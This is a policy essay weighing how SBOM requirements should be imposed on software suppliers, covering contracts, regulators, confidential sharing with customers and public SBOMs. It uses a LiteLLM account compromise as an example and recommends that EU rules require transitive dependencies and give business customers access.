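Contracts are the most flexible way to require SBOMs, and they suit an agency that knows which of its systems are critical. But a contract that promises an SBOM only "on request" is of little use when a malicious version of a package has just appeared, because the supplier's lawyers may still have to agree on who can read the file. An agency that wants protection from malicious packages should ask for a new SBOM with every release and store it.

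Keeping SBOMs for regulators costs companies little but is of limited use. A regulator that asks for an SBOM two years later can punish a company for not having one, but it cannot help a customer on the day of an attack. The EU's requirement still has some value in an emergency because manufacturers that find malicious code in their products must also tell affected users, and a good SBOM helps them identify those users faster. This depends on the manufacturer being quick, competent and still in business. LiteLLM had an attacker in its accounts for eleven days in October without reacting, so customers have good reason to want SBOMs of their own.

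Sharing SBOMs with customers gives the most protection for commercial software. A hospital could search the SBOMs of all its AI products on the afternoon of an attack, instead of writing to each supplier. Keeping SBOMs current is a burden, especially for services that change several times a day. Officials at the July meeting wanted suppliers to send changes automatically from computer to computer, but thought of this as a dream. A reasonable start would be to require a new SBOM for each release of installed software, and to require online services to let customers check whether a named package is running. Such a lookup would also keep most of the list hidden from attackers.

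Public SBOMs make most sense for open-source software, where anyone can already read the code. GitHub can generate them with little work from the maintainer, though they are often incomplete. Making commercial suppliers publish theirs would let researchers find every affected product after an attack and warn the suppliers. It would also let attackers search for which companies depend on which packages. For online services, the extra help to researchers probably does not justify that risk, and customers can get most of the benefit from a confidential SBOM.

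On this evidence, the case for compulsion is fairly strong for commercial suppliers and weak for volunteers. Suppliers should have to keep a complete SBOM for each release and share it with business customers who ask for it, and those customers should have to keep it confidential. Regulators would need to check a sample of SBOMs against the finished products, because a penalty for having no SBOM only encourages companies to produce one, however poor. The requirement should cover new products first, as the EU's does, so that companies do not spend their security budgets documenting 30-year-old software.

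The EU is closest to such a rule but would need to change two things. It should require SBOMs to list transitive dependencies, which the Commission may be able to do through its power to specify what an SBOM contains. It should also give business customers a right to see the list, which would probably require an amendment to the Act. The first change matters more, because neither customers nor the manufacturer can find a package like LiteLLM in a list of only top-level dependencies. If the Commission acts before December 2027, companies now buying SBOM tools can choose ones that list transitive dependencies.
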